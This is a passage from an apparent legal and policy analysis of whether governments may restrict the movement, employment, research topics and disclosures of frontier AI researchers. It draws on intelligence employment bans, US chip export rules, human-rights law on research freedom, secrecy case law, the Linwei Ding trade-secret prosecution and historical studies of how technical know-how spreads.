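Congress went further after a scandal in the United Arab Emirates. In January 2019 Reuters revealed that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had worked on Project Raven, a secret Emirati operation that hacked the phones and computers of foreign governments, militants and human rights activists. Many of the operatives had learned their methods at the National Security Agency. The work began under an American contractor and later moved to an Emirati company, DarkMatter, which offered higher pay to operatives willing to transfer.

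In September 2021 three of the men, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, reached an agreement with American prosecutors. They accepted that they had provided hacking services to a foreign government without the necessary export licence, and agreed to pay almost $1.7 million between them to avoid a trial. They also agreed never to hold an American security clearance again.

The following March, Congress restricted such jobs directly. For 30 months after leaving a sensitive intelligence position, a person may not do work related to security, intelligence or the military for a foreign government, or for a company that it controls or largely finances. In December 2022, Congress made the ban permanent for six countries, including China and Russia. Breaking the law is punishable by up to five years in prison.

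The export rules had already made the three men's conduct illegal, so opponents could argue that the new law was unnecessary. But prosecutors reached the men only after years of hacking, when DarkMatter had already benefited from their skills. A ban on taking the job gives officials something simpler to check, and lets them check it earlier. It also leaves a former analyst free to visit Dubai, as long as she does not train the Emirati government's hackers.

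Unlike Lithuania's ban on former KGB officers, the law lets former staff work for almost any private company at home, and intelligence chiefs can waive the 30-month restriction in individual cases. The permanent ban is harder to defend. Someone who leaves at 30 will know little of current value at 60, but the state does not have to show in each case that she is still a risk, and she receives no compensation for the jobs she cannot take. However, anyone hired since 2022 knew of these conditions when they entered government service, and the countries on the permanent list make up a small part of the world's job market.

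A frontier AI researcher at a private company, by contrast, has never worked for the state, and the secrets she knows belong to her employer. A legislature could still adopt a similar rule for people who had led large training runs, but it would need to define those jobs clearly, and it would have a stronger case if it paid the people it restricted.

### The 2022 rule on American chip engineers in China

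On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department published controls on China's chip industry. Most of them concerned machines and chips, but one required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at plants in China. The term "US persons" covers American citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, and anyone physically in the United States. The rule applied to plants making logic chips at roughly 14 or 16 nanometres and below, or either of two kinds of advanced memory chips.

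Support included delivering, installing and servicing equipment, even if no American product was involved. An American engineer in Wuhan could no longer repair a Japanese machine at an advanced memory plant, although a Japanese engineer could. By default, officials would refuse applications for permission to work at a Chinese-owned plant.

Within days, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. The American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and many of them had to choose between keeping their job and keeping their American citizenship. Some Americans stayed, contrary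 to a widely shared claim that every American in the industry had resigned overnight. Gerald Yin, for example, remained head of the equipment maker AMEC, which later reported that he had become a Chinese citizen again.

The rule was harsher on the engineers it covered than most non-competes. It had no end date, took effect five days after publication and provided no pay. Someone who had spent fifteen years building a career in Shanghai could keep her flat and passport but could no longer do her work. She could have her case reviewed only by applying for a licence, which was of little use for work at a Chinese-owned plant because applications were presumed to be refused. In October 2023 the department exempted many people who worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so an American at ASML was exempt but an American at Yangtze Memory was not.

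The government could answer that its aim was serious, since advanced chips can help China's military design weapons, and that the rule left people free to do any other work. It is hard to tell how well the rule served that aim, because the same package also cut off equipment, so the plants lost machines, spare parts and engineers at the same time.

The 2022 rule does not cover Americans who go to China to train AI models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that they may need a licence if they know the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but they can still do ordinary commercial work. If the department extended the rule to frontier training, an American graduate student who had never worked on a large training run could not join a laboratory in Beijing, while a Canadian who had led such runs in San Francisco for six years could join once she had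 moved back to Toronto. A restriction based on a person's past work, with a fixed end date, would match the risk better than one based on nationality. However, it would be harder to enforce against the Canadian, because the United States would need Canada's help to punish her.

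## Freedom of research and the human right to science

The 2022 chip rule left American engineers free to do the same work in the United States. A ban on a research topic would stop researchers from doing that research even in their own country, so it would restrict their freedom of scientific research as well as their freedom to work.

### Three rights that people confuse

Under Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), everyone has the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications, and states undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research" (Articles 15(1)(b) and 15(3)). Neither the ICESCR nor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights names academic freedom, which is the freedom of scholars to teach, study and criticise, and of universities to govern themselves. Shaheed (2024),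 the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to education, proposed recognising it as a separate human right, grounded in several existing treaty provisions.

An AI method for reading chest scans can involve three different rights. A patient at a rural clinic who wants a diagnosis is claiming the benefits of science. An engineer who wants to test whether the method works with a tenth of the data is claiming freedom of research. A professor who wants to keep her job after publishing doubts about the method's accuracy needs academic freedom. A ban on research that raises general AI capability would affect some people like the engineer immediately, and the patient only later, if at all. It would affect the professor if it stopped her from teaching the banned methods.

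The most detailed official interpretation of Article 15 is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020). The Committee reads the right to benefit from science as including a right to take part in science, which belongs to amateurs as well as professionals, so a student who trains small models at home has a claim too. The comment is not binding, and Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that its influence depends on its legitimacy as a reading of the treaty. Germany and France have accepted a procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee, but Britain and China have not.

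### What research freedom includes

Under General Comment 25, researchers may set up independent institutions, choose the aims and methods of their work, and cooperate with colleagues at home and abroad. The state must protect their judgement from undue influence. They may also question whether a project is ethical and withdraw from it on grounds of conscience.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2017) gives researchers both a right and a responsibility to report their concerns about a project that undermines human welfare or is "dual use", meaning that people could use it for harm as well as good. An engineer who thought her team's next training run was dangerous could cite this when she left the project and explained why. The Recommendation is not a treaty, however, so she would need a national whistleblower law to protect her in court.

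UNESCO asks states to make it easier for researchers to travel into and out of their territory. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights lists developing international scientific contacts among the core obligations that states must meet as a priority. In doing so, states may not restrict the movement of people or knowledge more than Article 4 of the ICESCR allows.

This matters most in China, where the ICCPR's right to leave does not bind the government. An Alibaba engineer who needs official approval to attend a conference in Vancouver can still argue that China owes her the freedom to work with foreign scientists. That argument would not cover personal travel, such as a trip to visit her sister there.

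Travel controls can also change what people study. According to Matias (2026), in *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation*, the US State Department announced a policy in May 2025 of excluding foreigners who study misinformation, content moderation and certain other subjects. One young computer scientist responded by changing their research focus and avoiding travel abroad, even though employers in the field value talks given in other countries. A federal court blocked the policy in July 2026. Exit controls on AI researchers could have a similar effect, because doctoral students might avoid topics that would limit their freedom to travel. A government that wanted less capability research might welcome that, but a loosely defined rule would also deter students from safety research.

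### When a state may restrict research

A limit on research must meet Article 4. In General Comment 25, as in its comment on health, the Committee interprets that article as requiring limits to be proportionate and the least restrictive option. The Committee accepts limits on the applications of science, for instance to keep products safe, and on the research process, for instance to protect participants in experiments. It is much more suspicious of limits on the content of research, for which states bear "a strict burden of justification".

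Restrictions on AI research can limit either its process or its content. A cap on computing power resembles a limit on process, because the experiment itself may produce a system that its developers cannot control. A ban on inventing more efficient training methods is a limit on content, because the danger comes from what people would learn. The draft AI agreement contains both, and its research ban would have to meet the stricter standard.

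The Committee also requires limits to respect a state's core obligations. This requirement is circular here and adds little, because the relevant obligation is to remove limits on research that are incompatible with Article 4.

General Comment 25 discusses one existing ban on research. International drug treaties class some substances as harmful and medically worthless, which makes it harder for scientists to study them. The Committee objected that some of these classifications had too little scientific support, and gave the example of cannabis, which can help people with certain kinds of epilepsy. It said the research bans should comply with Article 4 and states should regularly review their policies, but it did not call the bans unlawful. The same problem could arise in AI if officials classed a method as dangerous and thereby stopped the experiments that might prove them wrong. An exception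 for supervised experiments would reduce this problem.

Supporters of a ban would probably cite the precautionary principle, under which a state acts against a possible unacceptable harm without waiting for scientific certainty. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights counts harm as unacceptable if it threatens human life or is serious and effectively irreversible, and an AI catastrophe would meet both criteria. But the Committee notes that applying the principle to research is controversial, and that any limit on research must still satisfy Article 4. Precaution can justify a government acting before it has proof, but the government must still look for a milder measure. In controversial cases, the Committee wants the public to be told about the risks and to decide whether they are acceptable, which would be difficult if the evidence were secret.

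The Committee is more supportive of international agreements. It believes AI and other emerging technologies need global regulation, and it urges states to promote treaties against the risks of dangerous technologies, such as AI-based autonomous weapons. A treaty on frontier AI would fit this advice, as long as the governments that joined it still respected research freedom.

The UN's Special Rapporteur on cultural rights has taken a similar position. Xanthaki (2024) insisted that scientific freedom must be guaranteed, and Xanthaki (2025) called for urgent measures to make the use of AI comply with human rights. These demands are compatible because a government can restrict how people use AI systems without restricting what they study.

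### Researchers at private companies

Most frontier research takes place in companies, so the reach of the right to science depends largely on whether their staff count as scientific researchers. UNESCO's Recommendation explicitly includes them. It applies whatever the employer's legal status or the motive for the research, and it covers testing and refining a technology as well as basic science. The Committee also accepts that businesses do much of the world's research, and it requires states to stop private investors from restricting researchers' scientific freedom.

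The main argument for excluding company staff is that the Committee, following UNESCO, defines science partly by the sharing of findings and peer review, and an AI company that keeps its training methods secret does not share those findings. But the definition describes an enterprise of "humankind", so it need not be read as a condition on every project. If every project had to meet it, a vaccine researcher would have no protection until she published.

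No EU law yet defines research in its operative provisions (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*), but the European Commission has proposed adding a definition to the EU's data protection law. Other EU laws might then adopt that definition, so a narrow one could weaken the position of company researchers. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has defined research broadly since 1973, as any serious and planned attempt to discover the truth, and most German legal scholars think this includes research in companies.

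If company researchers are covered, a state has to justify a topic ban to them under Article 4, just as it would to a professor. They do not gain a right to use the company's chips, and their employer can still cancel a project. Routine product work probably would not count as research. The same engineer might investigate why large models lose track of long arguments and also make a shopping assistant sound friendlier. Only the first task is clearly research, but a ban on large training runs could stop both.

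Coverage would also help the engineer against her employer. UNESCO asks employers to protect researchers from retribution when they exercise their rights, including the right to withdraw from a project. A company could move her to other work but should not punish her for refusing to help with a dangerous training run.

### The EU Charter and the German Basic Law

Article 13 of the EU Charter requires that scientific research be "free of constraint" and that states respect academic freedom. Article 52(1) nevertheless allows limits that pass a test much like the ICCPR's.

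According to *Mapping Article 13* (Kosta and Müller-Elmau, 2026), the EU's highest court has ruled on Article 13 only once. In 2017 Hungary began requiring foreign universities to teach in their home country as well. Those from outside the European Economic Area also needed a treaty between Hungary and their home state. EUA, an association of European universities, reported that the Central European University moved most of its operations from Budapest to Vienna as a result. In *Commission v. Hungary* (Case C-66/18, 2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that these rules could deprive universities of the independent organisation they need for research and teaching. It also found that the rules did not serve the general-interest aims Hungary had cited.

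The judgment gives little guidance on topic bans, because preventing an AI catastrophe would clearly be a legitimate aim. It gives more guidance on when the Charter applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated a world trade agreement that the EU had joined as part of EU law, so Hungary had to respect the Charter when carrying out its duties under that agreement. If the EU itself joined an agreement to halt frontier AI, French and German laws implementing it would probably have to respect Article 13 for the same reason.

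EU protection may soon become more specific. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would strengthen freedom of research, as reported in ABC Color's *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica* (2026). Researchers could formulate their own questions, and public authorities could not make those questions subject to "political or ideological approval", according to Maassen and Palmowski's *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom* (2026). A board of scientists that reviewed AI projects only for danger might be compatible with this, but a body whose classifications the American and Chinese governments could veto would be harder to defend. The proposal could still change, as the European Parliament and the Council have only now begun to consider it, according to EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026).

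Raffaela Kunz argues that even a review meant to protect research can bring it under political control. In a chapter of the book by Kosta and Müller-Elmau, she discusses a Dutch bill to screen researchers and master's students who work with "sensitive knowledge". She accepts that protecting science from espionage is a legitimate aim, but worries that governments increasingly treat research as a tool of security and economic policy.

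Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law appears to protect research more strongly than the Charter does. It declares research free and, unlike many other articles, contains no clause allowing parliament to limit the right. Only another constitutional value can justify a restriction, so a government could not ban a line of research simply to protect German companies from competition. But it could rely on the right to life, which the constitution also protects. The courts would then look for a solution that preserved as much as possible of both rights.

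A government might be able to justify restricting research even when the danger is scientifically uncertain. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of planting sites and liability to neighbouring farmers, although scientists had not settled the long-term effects. But those rules let researchers continue. A complete ban on a field of study would limit the right much more, so the government would probably need stronger evidence of danger.

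### Cloning, pathogens and chemical weapons

Article 4 requires any limit to be set out in law, so researchers must be able to know in advance what a ban covers. Governments have defined such limits for other dangerous kinds of science.

The clearest example is the ban on cloning people. A 1998 protocol to a Council of Europe convention forbids creating a human being who is genetically identical to another, and the EU Charter also prohibits reproductive cloning. Britain's 2001 law made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation, but scientists could still study cloned embryos under licence. The ban was easy to define because it covered a single physical act, which requires a clinic and a patient and comes after most of the science. There was also little money to be made by breaking it. A new training method involves no such act, and AI companies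 would gain a great deal from using it. Starting a very large training run is a closer equivalent, but a rule against that would restrict the use of chips, not the study of algorithms.

Research on pathogens is more like AI research, because the knowledge itself can be dangerous. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and influenza researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread between them through the air. Although the government named the viruses and the changes that worried it, it still found it difficult to draw the line between experiments that were covered and those that were not. The funding pause stopped about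 twenty projects, and officials later exempted around half of them. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with reviews of individual projects.

Officials could draw this line because they had a short list of known viruses and a physical property that scientists can test. Nobody can make a similar list of dangerous AI methods, since the most important ones may not exist yet. Reviewing individual projects could work for AI experiments that need thousands of chips, but not for an idea that someone can test on a single computer. The 2014 pause was also milder than a ban, because it withheld public money and left privately funded work legal.

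The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits the development of chemical weapons but allows research for peaceful purposes. It also limits quantities of the most dangerous chemicals. A laboratory can make less than 100 grams a year for medical or research purposes without declaring it, and a country may hold no more than one tonne. Inspectors can identify a nerve agent by its molecular structure. Purpose is a much less useful test for AI algorithms, because someone who makes training cheaper usually just wants a better product. Quantity limits cannot be applied to ideas. The draft agreement's limits on training runs are closer to the Convention than its research ban is, because computing power can be measured.

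The transformer shows how hard it is to classify algorithms in advance. When Google researchers introduced it in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. An official that year could reasonably have classed it as work on a particular application, which the draft agreement would allow. It became the basis of today's general-purpose systems, and by the time its importance was obvious, the method had been public for years.

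A state could ban a list of known methods, which would be clear but would not cover a new method as important as the transformer. A broader ban on anything that significantly raises general capability would catch more, but some researchers would learn that they had broken it only when they saw their results. Requiring intent would partly solve this problem. A law could define fairly clearly an offence that covers a team at a frontier company that sets out to halve the cost of training. It would not cover a graduate student who makes the same discovery while working on translation, even though her discovery would be just as dangerous.

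### Whether the right to science supports a ban

Supporters of a ban can also appeal to the right to science, because it belongs to everyone and not only to scientists. In General Comment 25, the Committee tells states to prevent or reduce health risks from research, to prioritize science that serves peace and human rights, and to let citizens participate in some decisions about the direction of research. If frontier AI could kill everyone, a ban would protect the people science is supposed to benefit. It would also stop a few thousand engineers from imposing that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it.

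Opponents can reply that the same people have a right to the benefits of the research. A woman with motor neurone disease might live to receive a new drug if a more capable system helped to design it next year, but not if governments halted progress for twenty years. The draft agreement would still allow medical AI, but this would only reduce the loss, because improvements in general systems often improve medical tools too. Public participation does not resolve the dispute either, because citizens might vote to continue the research, and a ban they voted for would still have to pass the limitation test.

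Both sides could accept that protecting people from a catastrophe is a legitimate aim and still disagree about whether a research ban is necessary. Opponents would point to limits on chips, large training runs and the release of dangerous systems, which intrude less on what people may study. Scher and colleagues answer that better algorithms would gradually make those limits useless. If so, a government could start with the milder limits and ban research only when better algorithms had begun to undermine them. But nobody can withdraw a method once it has spread, so a government that waited for clear evidence might act too late.

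## Secrecy duties and publication review as less intrusive measures

A government that fears the spread of a dangerous training method can leave researchers free to study, travel and change jobs, and restrict only what they disclose. Under the necessity step of the limitation test, it would have to explain why restricting disclosure was not enough before it stopped anyone from leaving the country. That would be difficult because, as the European Court observed in the Russian cases, people can send secrets abroad without leaving the country themselves. But secrecy duties restrict freedom of expression, so they need their own justification.

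### Classification and secrecy agreements

Officials classify information when they decide that its disclosure would damage national security. Only people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work may then see it. Americans who receive a clearance sign an agreement not to disclose classified information. The agreement binds them for life unless the government releases them.

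The 2009 presidential order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. An official therefore cannot classify a training method that Google developed with its own money. Under a 1951 law, officials can order private inventors to keep patent applications secret, and the inventors can claim compensation. But an AI company can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. To classify frontier methods, the government would need a contract with the company or a new law.

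The CIA also reviews what its former staff write. When Frank Snepp joined the agency in 1968, he promised to publish nothing about it without approval. He later published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified. Snepp still lost in the U.S. Supreme Court by six votes to three and had to give the government his profits. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

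The majority reasoned that Snepp had signed the agreement voluntarily, and that a former agent cannot judge alone which harmless-looking detail might expose a source. It added that if the CIA and an author disagreed about a passage, the agency would have to ask a court to stop its publication. Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected that the agreement existed to protect secrets and Snepp had revealed none.

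Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for former intelligence officers to disclose anything about their work without permission. The House of Lords upheld the ban in 2002 in the case of former MI5 officer David Shayler, partly because he could have asked for permission and challenged a refusal in court.

Publication review would suit a researcher who joined a classified government AI project. She would know the terms beforehand and could still visit her parents abroad, although she might need approval before giving a lecture. *Snepp* gives weaker support for requiring every engineer at a private company to sign a publication review agreement, because the majority relied on the special trust between the CIA and its agents. If nobody could work in the profession without signing, an engineer's consent would also mean little, as the European Court found with Russia's standard contracts.

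### Information that is secret from creation

Lawyers call nuclear weapon designs "born secret" because the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes them secret even if no official has classified them. The Act defines "Restricted Data" to include all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. A physicist who works out a bomb design on her own has therefore created Restricted Data, even if she has never held a clearance. She breaks the law if she shares it with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

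In 1979 the government used this rule against a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and *The Progressive* sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, saying the information was already public, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred publication of the technical passages. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and build one sooner.

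Warren relied heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, a later court could correct the mistake, but if he wrongly allowed it, the result might be nuclear war. A government could make the same argument against publishing an AI training method. But the argument favours the government whenever officials describe a large enough catastrophe, so a court also needs evidence that the particular publication would make that catastrophe more likely.

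In this case, experts disagreed about that evidence. The physicist Hans Bethe stated for the government that the public literature did not contain the article's design concepts. Expert statements in *The United States vs. The Progressive* placed the basic secret in eleven lines of the manuscript and suggested that many competent scientists could have worked it out from public sources.

The order lasted about six months. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. The article ran as the cover story that November, according to The Progressive. No appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

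Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would be at least as hard to define as a ban on research topics.

### A licence to publish code

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle, partly to show that the American export rules were absurd. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even for the paper describing it. They dropped the licence requirement for the paper only after he sued.

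In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges ruled for Bernstein. They held that source code counts as expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas, even though a computer can run it once it is compiled. They found the licensing rules unconstitutional because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, and could delay indefinitely by referring the application to the President. The rules also barred courts from reviewing the final decision.

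The judgment is no longer a precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, officials later backed away from the remaining rules and the trial court dismissed the case. Peter Junger, a law professor who had brought a similar challenge, wrote on LinuxSecurity that his case, *Junger v. Daley*, had become the leading one. In that case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges may also consider what the code can do.

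Requiring a licence to publish AI training code would face the same objections unless the law set clear criteria, a short deadline and a prompt appeal to a court. Model weights are a harder case because hardly anyone reads their billions of numbers to learn an idea. In this respect they resemble the machine-readable code on which the *Bernstein* judges expressed no opinion.

### People who never agreed to keep a secret

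Under the First Amendment, American courts presume that government orders blocking publication in advance are unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It lost, and two of the justices in the majority said the government had to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the sharing of information "regardless of frontiers", so it covers a conversation with a foreign colleague. The article allows restrictions that pass the limitation test. In General Comment 34, the Human Rights Committee objects to prosecuting researchers for sharing information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security.

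Both standards allow more restrictions on someone who accepted secrecy in exchange for access. She could have refused the job, she knew the rules, and she learned the secret only because the government trusted her with it. A student who discovers the same thing independently has made no such agreement. American trade-secret law allows independent discovery, while the Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for it. The student's paper may be as dangerous as a leak, but the government should have to produce strong evidence about that paper to stop it. If other people were close to the same result, stopping the paper would only gain the government time.

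Most frontier AI researchers have promised secrecy to their employer but not to the state. The employer can publish a method whenever it likes, so a government that wants the method kept secret has to persuade the employer or find a legal power to compel it.

Persuasion can work. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods, and Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have restricted access to the research. Such cooperation requires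 no new restriction on anyone's movements. But it depends on the companies' goodwill, and if two laboratories could find such weaknesses separately, a third probably could too.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The state can prosecute an employee who breaks a promise of secrecy. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of chips to train AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in about May 2022, while he was negotiating with a Chinese technology company. He later founded another.

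The Wire China reported from the trial that Ding avoided detection by pasting text and screenshots into a notes app, which removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for. While he was in China, an intern swiped his badge at the office. In early December 2023, a Google investigator questioned him by video about some of the uploads, had him sign a statement that he had deleted the files, and closed the case. Google discovered the rest of the uploads only about 19 months after the first ones, when an outsider reported that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing.

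A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

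In 2022, a Chinese businessman asked Ding about Google's confidentiality rules. Ding replied that they covered documents but not what a person knew after leaving the job. He was right about general skill, but American courts usually protect a specific trade secret even if a former employee has only memorized it.

### Security inside AI companies

Companies can make theft harder by restricting access to sensitive information. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI compartmentalized sensitive projects, so that while it was developing its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Anthropic announced the same year that access to its most sensitive model weights required a second person's approval, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Limits on data flow work well for weights, which are enormous files, but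 less well for a training recipe, which may fit on a single page.

These precautions are fairly recent. Some OpenAI staff raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026). After the bugging case at OpenAI this October, researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far this year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024.

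The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that OpenAI requires a government clearance for a senior investigator's post on its security staff. It also reports that a former director of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board, and that a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic on national security.

Security measures can intrude on employees' lives too. Huxiu describes advice to examine employees' finances and social contacts and to give them lie-detector tests, which US law bars most private employers from using.

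Secrecy rules may also deter people from reporting danger. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. Huxiu links the dismissals to an investigation into leaks. American trade-secret law protects people who report a suspected crime to the government in confidence, but a training run can be dangerous without being illegal. A state that made secrecy compulsory would therefore need to let researchers report serious risks to an independent authority.

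### When the secret has already gone

The main weakness of prosecution is that it often begins after the secret has leaked, and it cannot reach someone who has settled in a country that will not extradite her. A supporter of exit bans would say this makes the bans necessary.

Ding's case partly answers this objection. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, and did not need to, because copying a trade secret without permission can itself be a crime. FBI agents with a warrant searched his home and took his passport on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. That restriction was based on evidence about one man and did not affect his colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that after the verdict, the judge decided Ding was not a flight risk and left him free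 until sentencing. But the FBI was lucky with the timing, because Ding would already have left if the tip had come two weeks later.

If a suspect escapes, the government can still act against the companies that benefit. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's start-up, the programme that had invested in it and three related Chinese entities (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Sanctions may deter a company that wants American customers, but they would have little effect on a military laboratory.

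It is harder to stop a researcher who copies nothing but resigns and teaches what she remembers in Shenzhen. She breaks the law if she discloses a specific secret, but she may never face a court. Passing on only her general skill may not breach any secrecy duty. A government could cite this gap to justify a paid waiting period before she worked for certain foreign employers, but not to justify requiring all her colleagues to get permission to go on holiday.

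## Whether confining researchers would contain AI know-how

To pass the suitability step, a government must show that confining researchers would actually slow the spread of know-how. Know-how spreads in two ways. Someone can send information, such as a file or an explanation over the phone, or a skilled person can go and work alongside people who lack the skill. The controls affect these routes differently:

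| Control | Sending a training recipe abroad | Coaching a foreign team by video | Working beside a foreign team abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy duty | Forbids it | Forbids revealing specific secrets, but not using general skill | Forbids revealing specific secrets, but not using general skill |
| Ban on foreign employers | Does not cover it | Forbids it if she is working for them | Forbids it |
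| Exit ban | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Physically prevents it |
| Ban on contact with foreigners | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it, but she could still leave |

None of these controls stops a foreign laboratory from making the same discovery. An exit ban also leaves a researcher free to write and phone abroad, as the European Court pointed out in *Bartik*. The ban therefore helps contain know-how only if some of it can be learned by working side by side but not through messages and calls.

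### Lasers and nuclear weapons

The classic evidence that know-how moves with people comes from the sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The parts were fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

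Collins later gave Physics Today an example of what the written sources left out. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

This evidence supports exit bans less than it seems to. Of the 12 transfers Collins mapped, only four involved someone moving for a long period. An exit ban in Canada would have stopped Canadians from visiting Britain, but the British could still have visited Canada or phoned. Collins also found that scientists could keep know-how from competitors without a travel ban, by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing more.

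Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to frontier AI because building them took large organisations. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reprints a study he wrote with Graham Spinardi of how countries acquired the ability to build them. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists decided to copy it, but they had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and they needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. The British team's explosive castings shrank unevenly, and it filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

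The Soviet case suggests that documents are not enough to transfer know-how, and the British case suggests that a group of experienced people may not be enough either, because each person had seen only part of the work. The same could be true of a researcher who leaves an AI company after working on one part of a model with a thousand contributors.

But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without much personal contact with an earlier programme. Two Soviet weapons designers went to China, but their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Confining experts might have delayed these programmes, but it would not have prevented them. Nobody can say how long any delay would have been, because each country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years.

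A shortage of experts can hold back a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq bought specialised equipment and collected the published science, but its programme, which apparently began in the mid-1970s, had not produced a bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a lack of skilled staff as a major reason, although Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

AI know-how is probably easier to rebuild than nuclear weapons know-how. A Soviet engineer with a diagram of the bomb still had to learn to cast the explosives, while training code behaves much the same on any similar set of chips. An AI team can also test many ideas within days. The exception is judgment about the largest training runs, which last months and which few people have led.

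### Émigré scientists

Studies of émigré scientists give some idea of how long skilled people take to change a field. NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) summarises research on chemists who fled the Nazis. After 1933, American patenting rose by 31% in the fields where they worked. The increase came mainly from inventors new to those fields, many of whom had never patented before, and existing American inventors there did not become more productive. Some of the émigrés' students went on to train others, and the effect lasted into the 1950s.

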